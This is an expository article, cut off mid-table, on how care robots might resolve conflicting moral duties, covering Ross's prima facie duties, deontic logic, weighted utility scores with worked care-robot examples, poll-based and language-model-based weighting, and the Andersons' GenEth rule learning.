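# Conflicting duties in robots and the use of utility numbers to rank tasks

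## When a robot's duties conflict

Robots that work among people, such as carers, cleaners and machines that search rubble for survivors, often cannot meet all their obligations. This is an old problem in moral philosophy, known as the conflict of duties. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with making a machine's own behaviour ethically acceptable, have proposed several remedies. One is to give each task a number, called a utility, and have the robot do the task with the highest number. The idea of utility comes from economics and decision theory.

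In an invented example, a care robot in an assisted-living home has four tasks open at once. It could go and find a nurse for a resident in distress, or remind a man that his painkiller is due, although he has asked to postpone it. It could also bring a promised book to a woman who is waiting for it, or recharge its low battery. Its designers have built in five duties: to prevent harm, do good, respect people's wishes, keep promises and stay in working order.

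A task is something the robot could do next. A duty is a moral reason to act or to refrain, and it outlasts any particular task. A single task can involve several duties. Fetching the nurse serves the duties to prevent harm and to do good, but it may break the promise about the book. Giving the reminder also sets two duties against each other, because it could spare the man some pain but goes against what he asked for. Recharging helps nobody now, but in an hour the robot will depend on it to fulfill every other duty. Two tasks can also compete without any moral conflict, as when a robot has two equally dusty corridors to clean. A designer who wants to find the moral conflicts therefore has to look at the duties behind the tasks.

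### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts arise because two people want different things. Asaro (2006) opens *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* with a robot that has conflicting orders from two humans, and asks whether it should obey its owner, the more powerful person, or the one whose request is more ethical. People face such choices constantly, and each settles on their own scheme or on none. Asaro points out that a robot's scheme comes from its designers, who remain responsible for it even if the robot learns its rules. If the man's daughter tells the care robot to keep reminding him about the painkiller, both sides of the conflict fall under the same duty, respect for wishes, so ranking the five duties cannot resolve it.

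An order can also conflict with somebody's safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells an often-cited example from Plato, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who asks for it back while out of his mind. Protecting people matters more here than repaying a debt. The postponed painkiller is a much milder case of the same kind. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built a system called EthEl for roughly this situation. According to *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009), EthEl determines when to remind a patient about medication and when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor.

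Service also competes with the robot's own upkeep. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) simulates a vacuum-cleaning robot. Each step of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery, while each step of waiting on the dock restores three. Removing three units of dirt therefore requires two steps of charging, not counting travel or docking. Some messes permanently damage the robot, and others can injure a person who walks into the room unless the robot has warned them. When the battery or the robot's "health" runs out, the only action left is one that does nothing. This is the best argument for counting upkeep among a care robot's duties, because a robot with a flat battery cannot fetch anyone.

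Duties can also conflict because time is short. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, you have promised your elderly parents to clean their gutters today, and a friend to whom you owe a favour rings because her car has broken down and she needs a lift. You could do either, but the day is too short for both. Most conflicts in the assisted-living home are probably of this kind, and better scheduling can resolve some of them. The woman can have her book an hour later, much as Plato's friend can have his weapon back once he has recovered. But if the robot promised her the book by four o'clock, the conflict is real.

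### Ross's prima facie duties

The best-known account of such conflicts comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*. Someone who breaks a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident does right, in his view, because helping is "more of a duty" in those circumstances, though the promise still counts as a duty after it has been outweighed. Ross was arguing against two simpler theories, which he thought misdescribed ordinary moral thinking. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, never give way to a duty like relieving distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce the most good, so every conflict reduces to a question of how much good each act would produce.

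Ross called a duty of this sort a *prima facie* duty, meaning one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that might turn out to be false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation, one of several that together settle what a person actually ought to do. He listed such duties but didn't claim that the list was complete.

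| Ross's duty | What it rests on | Nearest duty of the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | A promise, explicit or implied | Keep promises |
| Reparation | One's own earlier wrongful act | None |
| Gratitude | Services that others have done | None |
| Justice | Happiness out of proportion to merit | None |
| Beneficence | People whose condition one can improve | Do good |
| Self-improvement | One's own virtue or intelligence | None |
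| Non-maleficence | Not injuring others | Prevent harm |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross ended with five basic duties, having folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence. Two of the robot's duties match none of these. One is respect for wishes, which comes from medical ethics, where it is called autonomy. The other is staying in working order, which is not what Ross meant by self-improvement and is hard to see as a moral reason except because people rely on the robot.

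The last row is also only a loose match. Ross's non-maleficence is a duty not to injure. The care robot has not injured the resident in distress, so for Ross fetching the nurse would fall under beneficence. Anderson and Anderson use a wider sense, in which allowing preventable harm also counts against the duty. Ross took the duty not to injure to be more stringent than the duty to do good, so a designer who classes fetching the nurse as preventing harm may give that task more weight than Ross would.

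Ross uses a numerical example to argue that keeping promises is a separate duty, and that its weight isn't simply the good it does. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B. If only the amount of good matters, the promise should be broken. Ross thinks that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. His opponents reply that the sums leave out general trust, which a kept promise strengthens (add *x*) and a broken one weakens (subtract *y*). Ross then supposes that the immediate good of breaking the promise is 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Subtracting *y* for the loss of trust leaves 1,000 + *x* + *z*, against 1,000 + *x* for keeping it. Breaking the promise still produces more good by *z*, so his opponents must again favour breaking it, however small *z* is.

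This seems right, but it leaves open what the promise was. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a critic of Ross in the 1930s, imagined a man who promises to replace a string on a friend's violin, just before the friend falls ill and can never play again. Ross said that people would ordinarily consider such a promise void. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his opponents can explain this more easily than he can, since the new string would do no good. Whoever programs the care robot to keep promises also has to program when a promise lapses, for instance when the woman has already borrowed the book from a neighbour.

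Ross gave no general ranking of his duties, but he thought that some usually weigh more than others. Not injuring people usually outweighs doing good, and so does keeping a promise, unless the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. This does not settle particular cases, since the distress might turn out to be a pair of mislaid glasses, and the book might be one that the woman wants to read aloud at a friend's bedside that evening. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) write in *Deontological ethics* that Ross denies there is an algorithm. One can only study the situation and form a considered opinion, which Ross says is never more than an opinion. He thought the general principles were as certain as the axioms of arithmetic, but a verdict on a particular act carries a moral risk.

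Anderson and Anderson like the theory for machines because a designer can choose a set of duties for one domain and add or drop duties later. They object that it ends in an appeal to intuition, which is no use to a machine. They doubt that intuition serves people much better, because people's intuitions differ, people sometimes have none, and they tend to favour their own interests.

### Why logic does not settle it

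Perhaps a robot could do without intuition and reason its way out. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, writes $OA$ for "A ought to be the case", and Kasenberg and Scheutz use it to define a conflict:

$$\text{Conflict}(A,B) \leftrightarrow OA \land OB \land \neg\Diamond(A \land B)$$

In words, A is obligatory, B is obligatory, and A and B are not possible together. This formula is slightly too broad. If the book has gone missing, the robot cannot fetch it at all, so the formula makes fetching the book conflict with every other obligation the robot has. The definition of a dilemma in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this by also requiring that the agent can do each act separately. Whether A and B conflict also depends on how precisely the designer describes them. "Fetch the nurse" and "fetch the book" are possible together over an afternoon, but "fetch the nurse now" and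 "fetch the book now" are not.

Standard deontic logic does not allow for such a case, because one of its principles is that if A is obligatory, then not-A is not obligatory. As Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) explain, a pair of obligations to do A and to refrain from A is therefore a contradiction in that logic, and anything follows from a contradiction. Even without this principle, two inferences bring the problem back. Nair illustrates both with everyday cases in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*. The first is that an obligation carries over to whatever it entails, so if drivers ought to stay under fifty miles per hour, they ought to stay under a hundred. The second is that if Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do public service, and he ought not to fight, then he ought to do public service. Both inferences look harmless in these cases, but they cause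 trouble when applied to the care robot's conflicting duties.

1. The robot ought to fetch the nurse now.
2. The robot ought to fetch the book now.
3. It cannot do both, so fetching the book now means not fetching the nurse now. By the speed-limit inference, it ought not to fetch the nurse now. (The inference has to cover physical as well as logical consequences here.)
4. Fetching the nurse now makes it true that the robot either fetches the nurse now or sets off the fire alarm. By the speed-limit inference again, from step 1, the robot ought to do one or the other.
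5. It ought to do one or the other, and by step 3 it ought not to fetch the nurse. By Smith's inference, it ought to set off the fire alarm.

The same argument works with any act in place of the fire alarm, so everything is obligatory. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. Most readers will hesitate to accept step 4, and some logicians reject it. Nair answers that the speed-limit case can be seen as a step of the same form, from "drive at 49 or 48 or less" to "drive at 99 or 98 or any lower speed", so anyone who rejects step 4 needs to account for the speed-limit case too.

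Logicians disagree about how to fix this problem. Goble (2009), in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'*, finds several existing proposals unsatisfactory and offers a new logic that meets his three criteria for adequacy. Nair argues that no deontic logic in the strict sense can avoid the explosion while keeping both everyday inferences. He looks instead to a theory of reasoning, where the ordinary rules of logical consequence need not all hold.

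This dispute is less pressing for a robot's designer than it sounds. If one of the repairs works, the robot no longer has an obligation to set off the fire alarm, but it still has no way to decide whether to go for the nurse or the book. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore ask for two mechanisms, one to stop the inconsistency from spreading and another to choose between the conflicting obligations. They first rank obligations by strength, so that when two conflict, the robot may neglect the weaker one. This doesn't resolve the conflict when the two have equal priority or the ranking does not compare them. So they also give each norm a weight, a real number, and have the robot keep the compatible set of norms with the largest total weight. The robot can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, since in their simulation it loses a unit of battery at every step it waits away from its dock.

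### Utility numbers

A utility is a number that a designer gives to a task or an outcome, with higher numbers for the ones the robot should prefer. If the robot only picks the top task, only the order of the utilities matters, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as 400, 30, 2 and 1. If the designer adds utilities together or multiplies them by probabilities, the distances between them also matter, and the designer needs to justify those distances, which a ranking alone would not require.

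The word "utility" suggests utilitarianism, but a utility need not measure happiness, or even good produced. Suppose a designer agrees with Ross that a robot should keep a promise that produces 1,000 units of good, even if breaking it would produce 1,001. The designer could subtract 200 for breaking the promise. Breaking it then scores 801 against 1,000 for keeping it, and the robot keeps the promise unless breaking it would produce more than 1,200 units of good. Ross would presumably have objected to any fixed deduction, but his objection would be to using a numerical scale, not to how the scale treats promises.

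The designer scores each task on each duty by how far the task satisfies or violates it, then combines the scores into one utility, using weights that set how much each duty counts. Because tasks take time and drain the battery, the robot has to plan several steps ahead and account for the harm of postponing a duty. It chooses the option with the highest total, subject to a rule about when a new task may interrupt one it has already accepted. The designer protects certain duties with constraints that remove options before the robot compares totals. The designer also tests the robot's choices against the judgments of people, who may have to make some of the decisions themselves.

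## Scoring tasks on each duty and adding the scores

The designer of the care robot can put its four tasks and five duties in a table. Each entry is a duty score, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction, with 0 if the task does not affect that duty.

| | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect wishes | Keep promises | Working order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | *4* | *1* | *2* | *2* | *1* | |
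| Find the nurse | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Give the reminder | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fetch the book | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Recharge | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum. If $s_i(t)$ is the score of task $t$ on duty $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that duty, then

$$U(t) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(t).$$

For the nurse this gives 4×2 − 2×1 − 1×1 = 5, and for the book 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the robot goes to get the nurse. The reminder and the battery both score 0.

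Several of the entries are debatable. Finding the nurse does some good as well as preventing harm, but the designer has entered it only under harm. A point under doing good would raise its total to 6. Fetching the book gets points under three duties, although the task is only to bring one book to one woman. The designer also treats omissions unevenly. Going for the nurse loses a point on promises because the book has to wait, but fetching the book loses nothing on harm, even though the resident stays in distress. If the designer scored that as −2, the book's total would fall from 4 to −4. The totals therefore depend a good deal on choices the designer makes before anyone discusses weights.

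### How easily the order changes

The nurse leads the book by one point. Subtracting the two rows shows what that lead depends on:

$$2w_{\text{harm}} > w_{\text{good}} + w_{\text{wishes}} + 2w_{\text{promises}}$$

Working order does not affect the comparison because both errands use the same amount of battery. With the other weights unchanged, the right-hand side is 7, so the nurse errand scores higher only if the harm weight is above 3.5. At a harm weight of 3, the book errand scores higher, by 4 to 3. Raising the weight on promises from 2 to 3 also puts the book errand ahead, by 5 to 4. It is hard to see how a designer could defend a harm weight of 4 and rule out 3.

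The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores. Suppose the designer changes the top harm score from 2 to 1.5. The resident's distress still ranks above the man's pain, and his pain above no harm, but the nurse's total falls to 4×1.5 − 3 = 3, and the book ranks first.

The relabelling makes a difference because the original scores recorded more than an order. An ordinal scale records only which of two things is greater, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 1.5 are the same ordinal scale. An interval scale also records how the gaps compare. On a thermometer, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. The unit and zero point of an interval scale can be changed, but one gap cannot be stretched on its own. Such changes do not affect the ranking from a weighted sum if the weight is adjusted to match the new unit. If the harm scores 0, 1 and 2 become 10, 20 and 30, and the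 weight is cut from 4 to 0.4, every total rises by 4 and the order of the tasks stays the same.

Knowing that one harm is more severe than another is therefore not enough to add their scores. To score the resident's distress 2 and the man's pain 1, the designer has to claim that the step from his pain to her distress matters as much as the step from no harm to his pain. The nurse and the book tie at 1.75, so this claim has to be accurate to within a quarter of a point, and nobody can measure distress that precisely.

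Some comparisons are less sensitive to the weights. The nurse task scores higher than the reminder task unless the designer gives doing good more weight than preventing harm and respecting wishes combined, which would be an odd view. A designer learns more from checking which rankings hold across a reasonable range of weights than from the totals.

### What a ranking needs before it can become numbers

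A designer might instead rank whole tasks first and then look for numbers that fit the ranking. With finitely many options, such numbers exist whenever the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. One can prove this by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Here the nurse gets 4, the book gets 3, and the reminder and the battery get 2 each because they tie.

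Both conditions are also necessary, because any two real numbers are comparable and "at least as large as" is transitive. If someone puts the nurse before the book, the book before the reminder and the reminder before the nurse, no utilities can represent their ranking. The same is true if they think two of the tasks are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and the two are not equally good.

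Numbers obtained this way are only ordinal, so the robot cannot use them to weigh risks, such as the chance that the nurse is away from her station and the trip is wasted. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern addressed this kind of problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* by requiring a complete and transitive ranking of gambles as well as of sure outcomes. They added two conditions, which textbooks now usually state as follows.

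- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

A person who accepts all of these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The utilities then form an interval scale, and the gaps between them have meaning because they correspond to risks that the person would accept.

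The care robot's table can be tested this way. A successful trip to the nurse totals 5. If she is not there, the harm score is 0 and the total is −3. With a chance $p$ of finding her, the expected total is $8p - 3$, which exceeds the book's 4 only when $p$ is above 7/8. If the totals are utilities, the robot should deliver the book unless it is more than 87.5% sure of finding the nurse, and few carers would agree with that. If the designer thinks 60% is enough, the harm weight has to be about 5.8 instead of 4, although 4 looked reasonable when every outcome was certain.

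### What adding assumes

Adding the scores for each duty requires further conditions, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa analysed in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). With three or more duties, the main condition is preferential independence, which means that if two tasks fulfil some of the duties to the same degree, that degree must not affect which task the robot should prefer.

Adding scores can easily fail when the importance of one duty depends on another. On a quiet afternoon, delivering a promised book may matter more than charging the battery. On an afternoon when a resident is unsteady on her feet, charging may matter more, even though neither task reduces her risk, because the robot might have to fetch help later. The two tasks have the same harm score on each afternoon, so harm doesn't affect their ranking, and a weighted sum has to rank them the same way both times.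 The designer can fix this by giving charging a higher score when somebody is at risk, but then the score for working order includes a judgment about harm, and the two duties are no longer scored separately.

The requirement is stricter under uncertainty. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of meeting both of two duties or neither, and another offers an even chance of meeting only the first or only the second. Each duty has a 50% chance of being met in either gamble, so a weighted sum gives the two gambles equal value. Someone who would rather be sure of meeting at least one duty cannot express that preference with a weighted sum.

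Weighted sums also exclude some compromises. Suppose that one task scores 2 on harm and −1 on promises, a second scores −1 and 2, and a third scores 0 on both. With any positive weights, one of the first two tasks will beat the third, so the robot will never pick the only task that violates neither duty. The same problem arises in path planning. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) replaces the sum with a rule based on the worst weighted cost, and finds trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot. This alternative need not be slow. In one test, a robot arm in a simulated kitchen had to keep its path short, stay away from the stove and keep its hand low. The new search took 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 1,048 for the older solver.

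### Where the weights come from

Decision analysts often obtain weights by swing weighting. The designer imagines a task that scores −2 on every duty and asks people which one duty they would most like to raise to +2. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the other swings against it. Suppose they pick harm, then give 50 points each to wishes and promises and 25 each to doing good and working order. Dividing by 25 gives weights of 4 for harm, 2 each for wishes and promises, and 1 each for doing good and working order.

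The advantage of this method is that people compare amounts. Whether preventing harm is more important than keeping promises has no good general answer, because a bruise may matter less than a solemn promise. The range of possible scores also greatly affects how much each unit is worth. If promises could only score from −1 to +1, and people still gave that shorter swing 50 points, each unit of the promise score would be worth 25 points, as much as each unit of the harm score. A designer who collects "importance ratings" without stating the range cannot know which range people had in mind. The drawback is that people must imagine a task that fails every duty as badly as possible. Nobody has met such a task, so their answers may not be stable.

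Designers can also choose the weights themselves. This is inexpensive and leaves an identifiable person to answer for them, which matters if Asaro is right that designers remain responsible for a robot's scheme. In practice, designers choose by trial and error. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), which is about planning where to put clinics, notes that weighted sums typically need manual or repeated tuning. A designer who adjusts the weights until the robot's choices look right is in effect judging those test cases. The weights then deserve about as much trust as those judgments, and less in situations unlike the test cases.

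The weights are easier to justify if they reflect the views of the people concerned. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups consulted put residents' autonomy above care. A robot might motivate a resident to attend therapy but should not decide for them. One interviewee put safety first when staff might be unable to find a resident. The care robot's weights follow this order, with harm at 4, wishes at 2 and doing good at 1. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 would follow it equally well, but the robot would then fetch the book. The choice between the nurse and the book depends on the size of the gaps between the weights, and the interviews provide only their order.

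The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, went further and programmed a robot from a poll. AJung Moon, one of its members, describes the pilot in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). A robot carrying mail needs a lift that it cannot share with a person. The mail is urgent or not, the person is standing with nothing in hand, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, and is either waiting for the lift or already inside. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 scenarios. Eight people ranked four responses in each:

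- yield and take the next lift;
- do nothing and remain standing by the lift;
- refuse to yield, announce the urgent mail and ask the person to get out;
- explain that the errand is urgent and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

When the mail was urgent, talking to the person ranked as the most appropriate response and doing nothing as the least. When it was not urgent, yielding ranked first and refusing last. Neither the wheelchair nor the heavy load changed these results. The team then trained a learning algorithm, with the largest reward for the top response and the largest penalty for the bottom one, and ran the result on a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage.

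With only eight respondents, the poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks, and Moon reports no margins between the responses. The poll produced a verdict for each of twelve situations but no weights for duties, and a robot needs something more general to handle a thirteenth. The most useful result may be that people favoured having the robot find out more before anyone has to give way. The care robot could likewise ask the woman whether her book can wait, which might remove the conflict more easily than any set of weights.

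Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports another, larger Open Roboethics poll. More than 320 people answered, and their verdict depended on who owned the robot. Ownership is not one of the five duties, so a designer who used this poll to set the weight on respecting wishes would have to change the weight with the owner or add a column for ownership.

### Multipliers for means and empathy

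A fixed weight cannot capture moral distinctions that depend on how an outcome comes about. In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Wilson considers a robot called SAM whose owner, Patty, is distressed and refuses her medication. SAM could manipulate her by crying or threatening to shut down, give her the drug against her will, reason with her, or listen to her worries. Forcing the drug on her is the most direct way to complete the task, and a crude utility calculation might favour it.

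Wilson has SAM simulate each action, add up the utilities of the resulting states, and adjust them with two multipliers. The means multiplier enlarges the utility of anything that serves as a means to the goal. It comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect. The empathy multiplier adjusts utilities according to the robot's empathic response to the person's situation. Separate constraints rule out actions such as emotional manipulation before this calculation.

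Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action does good worth 8 and harm worth 6. If the harm is a side effect, the total is 2 and the robot goes ahead. If the harm is the means to the good and the multiplier is 1.5, the harm counts as 9, the total is −1, and the robot refrains. Two actions with identical duty scores can therefore have different totals, which is impossible in the care robot's table. This improves on plain addition, but someone still has to justify a multiplier of 1.5 rather than 1.2, which would give a total of 0.8 and let the robot go ahead.

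Wilson reports that the model's ratings correlated highly with human judgments on trolley problems, in which one person's death would save five. He had not yet tested the model on a robot that manages medication, and the correlation may not hold there. Empathy seems the riskier of the two multipliers in a care home, because a resident who hides her distress could receive less weight than one who shows it.

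### Language models as a source of priorities

Robots increasingly use large language models to plan their actions, and *Designing for Disagreement* (2026) points out that such a model in effect decides whom the robot helps first. One could therefore ask the model to assign numerical weights to the robot's moral duties, but no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The closest experiments either examine models' choices or use models to supply the scores.

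In the largest study, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 written dilemmas in which a robot can help only one side first. For instance, a therapy robot must choose whether to attend first to three residents with dementia or to one, and a companion robot whether to comfort a child or a grandparent first. They ran each combination of nine scenarios, four countries with their languages and four prompt styles 100 times per model, for a total of 57,600 decisions. They compared the results with the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey about self-driving cars that collected some 40 million choices. They tested whether a model favoured the many, the young or the high-status more strongly in countries where people do so more strongly.

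The models mostly did not, with an overall result of 0.086 on a scale where 1 means that every pair of countries is in the right order and −1 that every pair is reversed. Mistral Large did best, at 0.315. GPT-4o's treatment of status is more informative for anyone who wants weights. It chose the lower-status person every time in 9 of 16 care conditions and the higher-status person every time in 14 of 16 service conditions. No single weight on status yields both patterns. Need may explain part of the switch, however, because in the care scenario a homeless patient competes with a chief executive for a rehabilitation session, while in the service scenario an ordinary traveller competes with a celebrity for a new ticket.

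Only adding examples of each country's tendencies to the prompt helped consistently. But Ng and Kasneci wrote those examples to match the survey, which partly gave the models the answer. The survey is also a doubtful standard, because people's preferences about whom a car should spare may not apply to whom a robot should comfort first.

Telling a model which value to put first does not reliably work either. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested models that interpret images on 10,000 household scenes, each with several plausible actions that favour different values. The models leaned towards safety and neglected privacy. When told to prioritise a value that went against its own leanings, a model chose the wrong action 80% of the time. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2026) found that giving chat assistants a detailed ordering of values in their instructions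 improved agreement with the target ranking by 14%. The models also favoured harmlessness less, and users' autonomy more, in open-ended situations than in multiple-choice questions. Weights taken from a model's multiple-choice answers might therefore overstate how much it protects people in practice.

In other work, people set the weights and a language model estimates the scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a simulated household agent with seven values, such as achievement, hedonism and stewardship. A "persona" gives each value a weight, and the agent plans to maximise the weighted sum of its estimated gains. Over ten scenarios it averaged 17.08, against 11.91 for the best rival method, but the evaluator used the same formula that the agent plans to maximise. The agent's behaviour reflected the assigned weights no better than that of a much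 simpler method (0.80 against 0.81 on a measure of agreement). The simulated home also contains no other people, so the experiment leaves out duties to others, which make up most of a care robot's duties.

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model instead of human feedback to refine a learning agent's behaviour. The agent picks up the model's priorities during training, so a designer cannot read them as easily as a row of weights. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a design that keeps the priorities visible. A language model writes settings for a team of robots, and ordinary software does the optimisation. The settings include priority weights for sharing wireless capacity, with a higher weight for a robot that carries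 medical supplies. A care robot could divide the work in the same way. The model would propose a weight of 4 or 3 for harm, and a person could see the number, and how it affects the scores for the nurse and book tasks, before the robot acted on it.

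## Learning from ethicists' verdicts which duty prevails

In Michael and Susan Anderson's method, the main alternative to fixed weights, ethicists say which of two actions is better in a number of cases. A program then looks for a rule that fits all their verdicts, and the robot applies the rule to new cases. Ethicists may be able to give these verdicts even when they are unsure of the weights. For example, an ethicist may be sure that the care robot should find the nurse before it fetches the book, but unable to say whether its weight on harm should be 4 or 3.

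The Andersons began with Jeremy, a program that carried out Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian sums, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. The user rated how pleasant an action would be for each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added the results. The Andersons gave this up because the action with the highest total can violate one person's rights for the benefit of others. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) preferred Ross's theory, which combines duties about consequences with other kinds of duties. Ross left conflicts between duties to judgment, so the Andersons needed a procedure for resolving them.

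### From verdicts to clauses

The Andersons represent an action as a tuple, a list of duty scores in a fixed order, like a row of the care robot's table. A case is the difference between two tuples. Subtracting the book's row from the nurse's gives (2, −1, −1, −2, 0), so the nurse errand scores 2 higher on preventing harm, lower on doing good, wishes and promises, and the same on working order. If ethicists agree that the nurse comes first, this is a positive case and its reverse, (−2, 1, 1, 2, 0), is a negative case.

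The program looks for a principle $p(a_1, a_2)$ that holds for every positive case and no negative one. A principle is a set of clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for each duty:

$$p(a_1,a_2) \leftarrow \bigvee_{j}\ \bigwedge_{i}\ \Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}$$

Here $\Delta d_i$ is the score of $a_1$ on duty $i$ minus the score of $a_2$, and $v_{i,j}$ is the bound for that duty in clause $j$. The principle holds if at least one clause does, and a clause holds if every difference reaches its bound. All the bounds start at their minimum, so the principle holds for any pair. The program then raises bounds until the principle no longer holds for the negative cases. For the nurse and the book, it only needs to raise the bound on harm from −4 to −1. This gives one clause, Δharm ≥ −1, which an action satisfies unless it scores at least 2 lower than the other on preventing harm.

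Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, present a program that does this for any domain through dialogue with an ethicist. It uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from examples. They chose this method partly because it needs few examples, and cases on which ethicists agree are scarce. Their main illustration is a car that can take control from its driver. The numbers below are the scores of the better choice minus those of the worse one.

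| Case | Better choice | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
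| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no evident reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver has not braked for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

For case 1, the ethicist named three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. GenEth raised the bound on autonomy from −2 to −1, so that the principle covered the case but not its reverse. The principle did not cover case 2, because the better choice was worse on autonomy by 2. GenEth therefore raised the lane bound in the existing clause and added a new clause. The principle now held if lane and autonomy were both at least −1, or if lane was at least 1.

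Case 3 brought in two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people, but it changed no bounds because the principle already gave the right answer. Case 4 needed wider ranges of scores and a third clause. After four cases the principle held if any of these conditions did:

- lane ≥ 1;
- collision ≥ 1;
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3.

This principle gives the wrong answer in both remaining cases. When a person is in front of the car, leaving the driver in control scores 2 higher on autonomy and 2 lower on harm, which satisfies the last condition. Taking control satisfies none of the conditions, so the car would let the driver hit the person. Including case 6 corrects the mistake, but this depended on somebody thinking of that case.

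From all six cases GenEth learned five clauses:

- lane ≥ 1;
- collision ≥ 1;
- harm ≥ 1;
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1;
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1.

Anderson and Anderson read the fourth clause as preventing speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They accept that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system has to do, and expect more cases to refine the principle.

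GenEth also helps the ethicist find the duties. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a duty that only one case involves, or use finer degrees for an existing duty. This gives GenEth an advantage over a table that a designer fills in alone, because the contradictions show where the scores have left something out.

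A weighted sum picks the better choice in all six driving cases, so they do not need clauses, though the Andersons do not mention this. Weights of 1 for collision, autonomy and speed, and 2 for lane and harm, give the cases totals of 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2, where a positive total favors the better choice. Equal weights also pick the better choice in every case except 2 and 6, which tie.

### Cases that no fixed weights fit

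Fixed weights can fail in other cases. Suppose ethicists agree that a resident's mild refusal outweighs a slight harm, with 1 point at stake on each duty, and that a grave harm outweighs a firm refusal, with 2 points at stake on each. The first verdict requires $w_{\text{wishes}} > w_{\text{harm}}$ and the second requires $2w_{\text{harm}} > 2w_{\text{wishes}}$, so no pair of weights satisfies both.

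The designer can fix this example by changing the scores. If a grave harm counts as 4 instead of 2, a weight of 1 on harm and 1.5 on wishes works. The mild refusal wins by 1.5 to 1, and the grave harm wins by 4 to 3. The robot still adds up weighted scores, but a grave harm now counts as four times as bad as a slight one instead of twice as bad.

In the 2014 paper, Anderson and Anderson say they proved formally in 2006 that linear weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. They were then working on MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson and colleagues state the claim about weights without deriving it, but the four cases they used to train MedEthEx are enough to prove it. In the table, $h$, $b$ and $a$ are the weights on preventing harm, benefiting the patient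 and respecting autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
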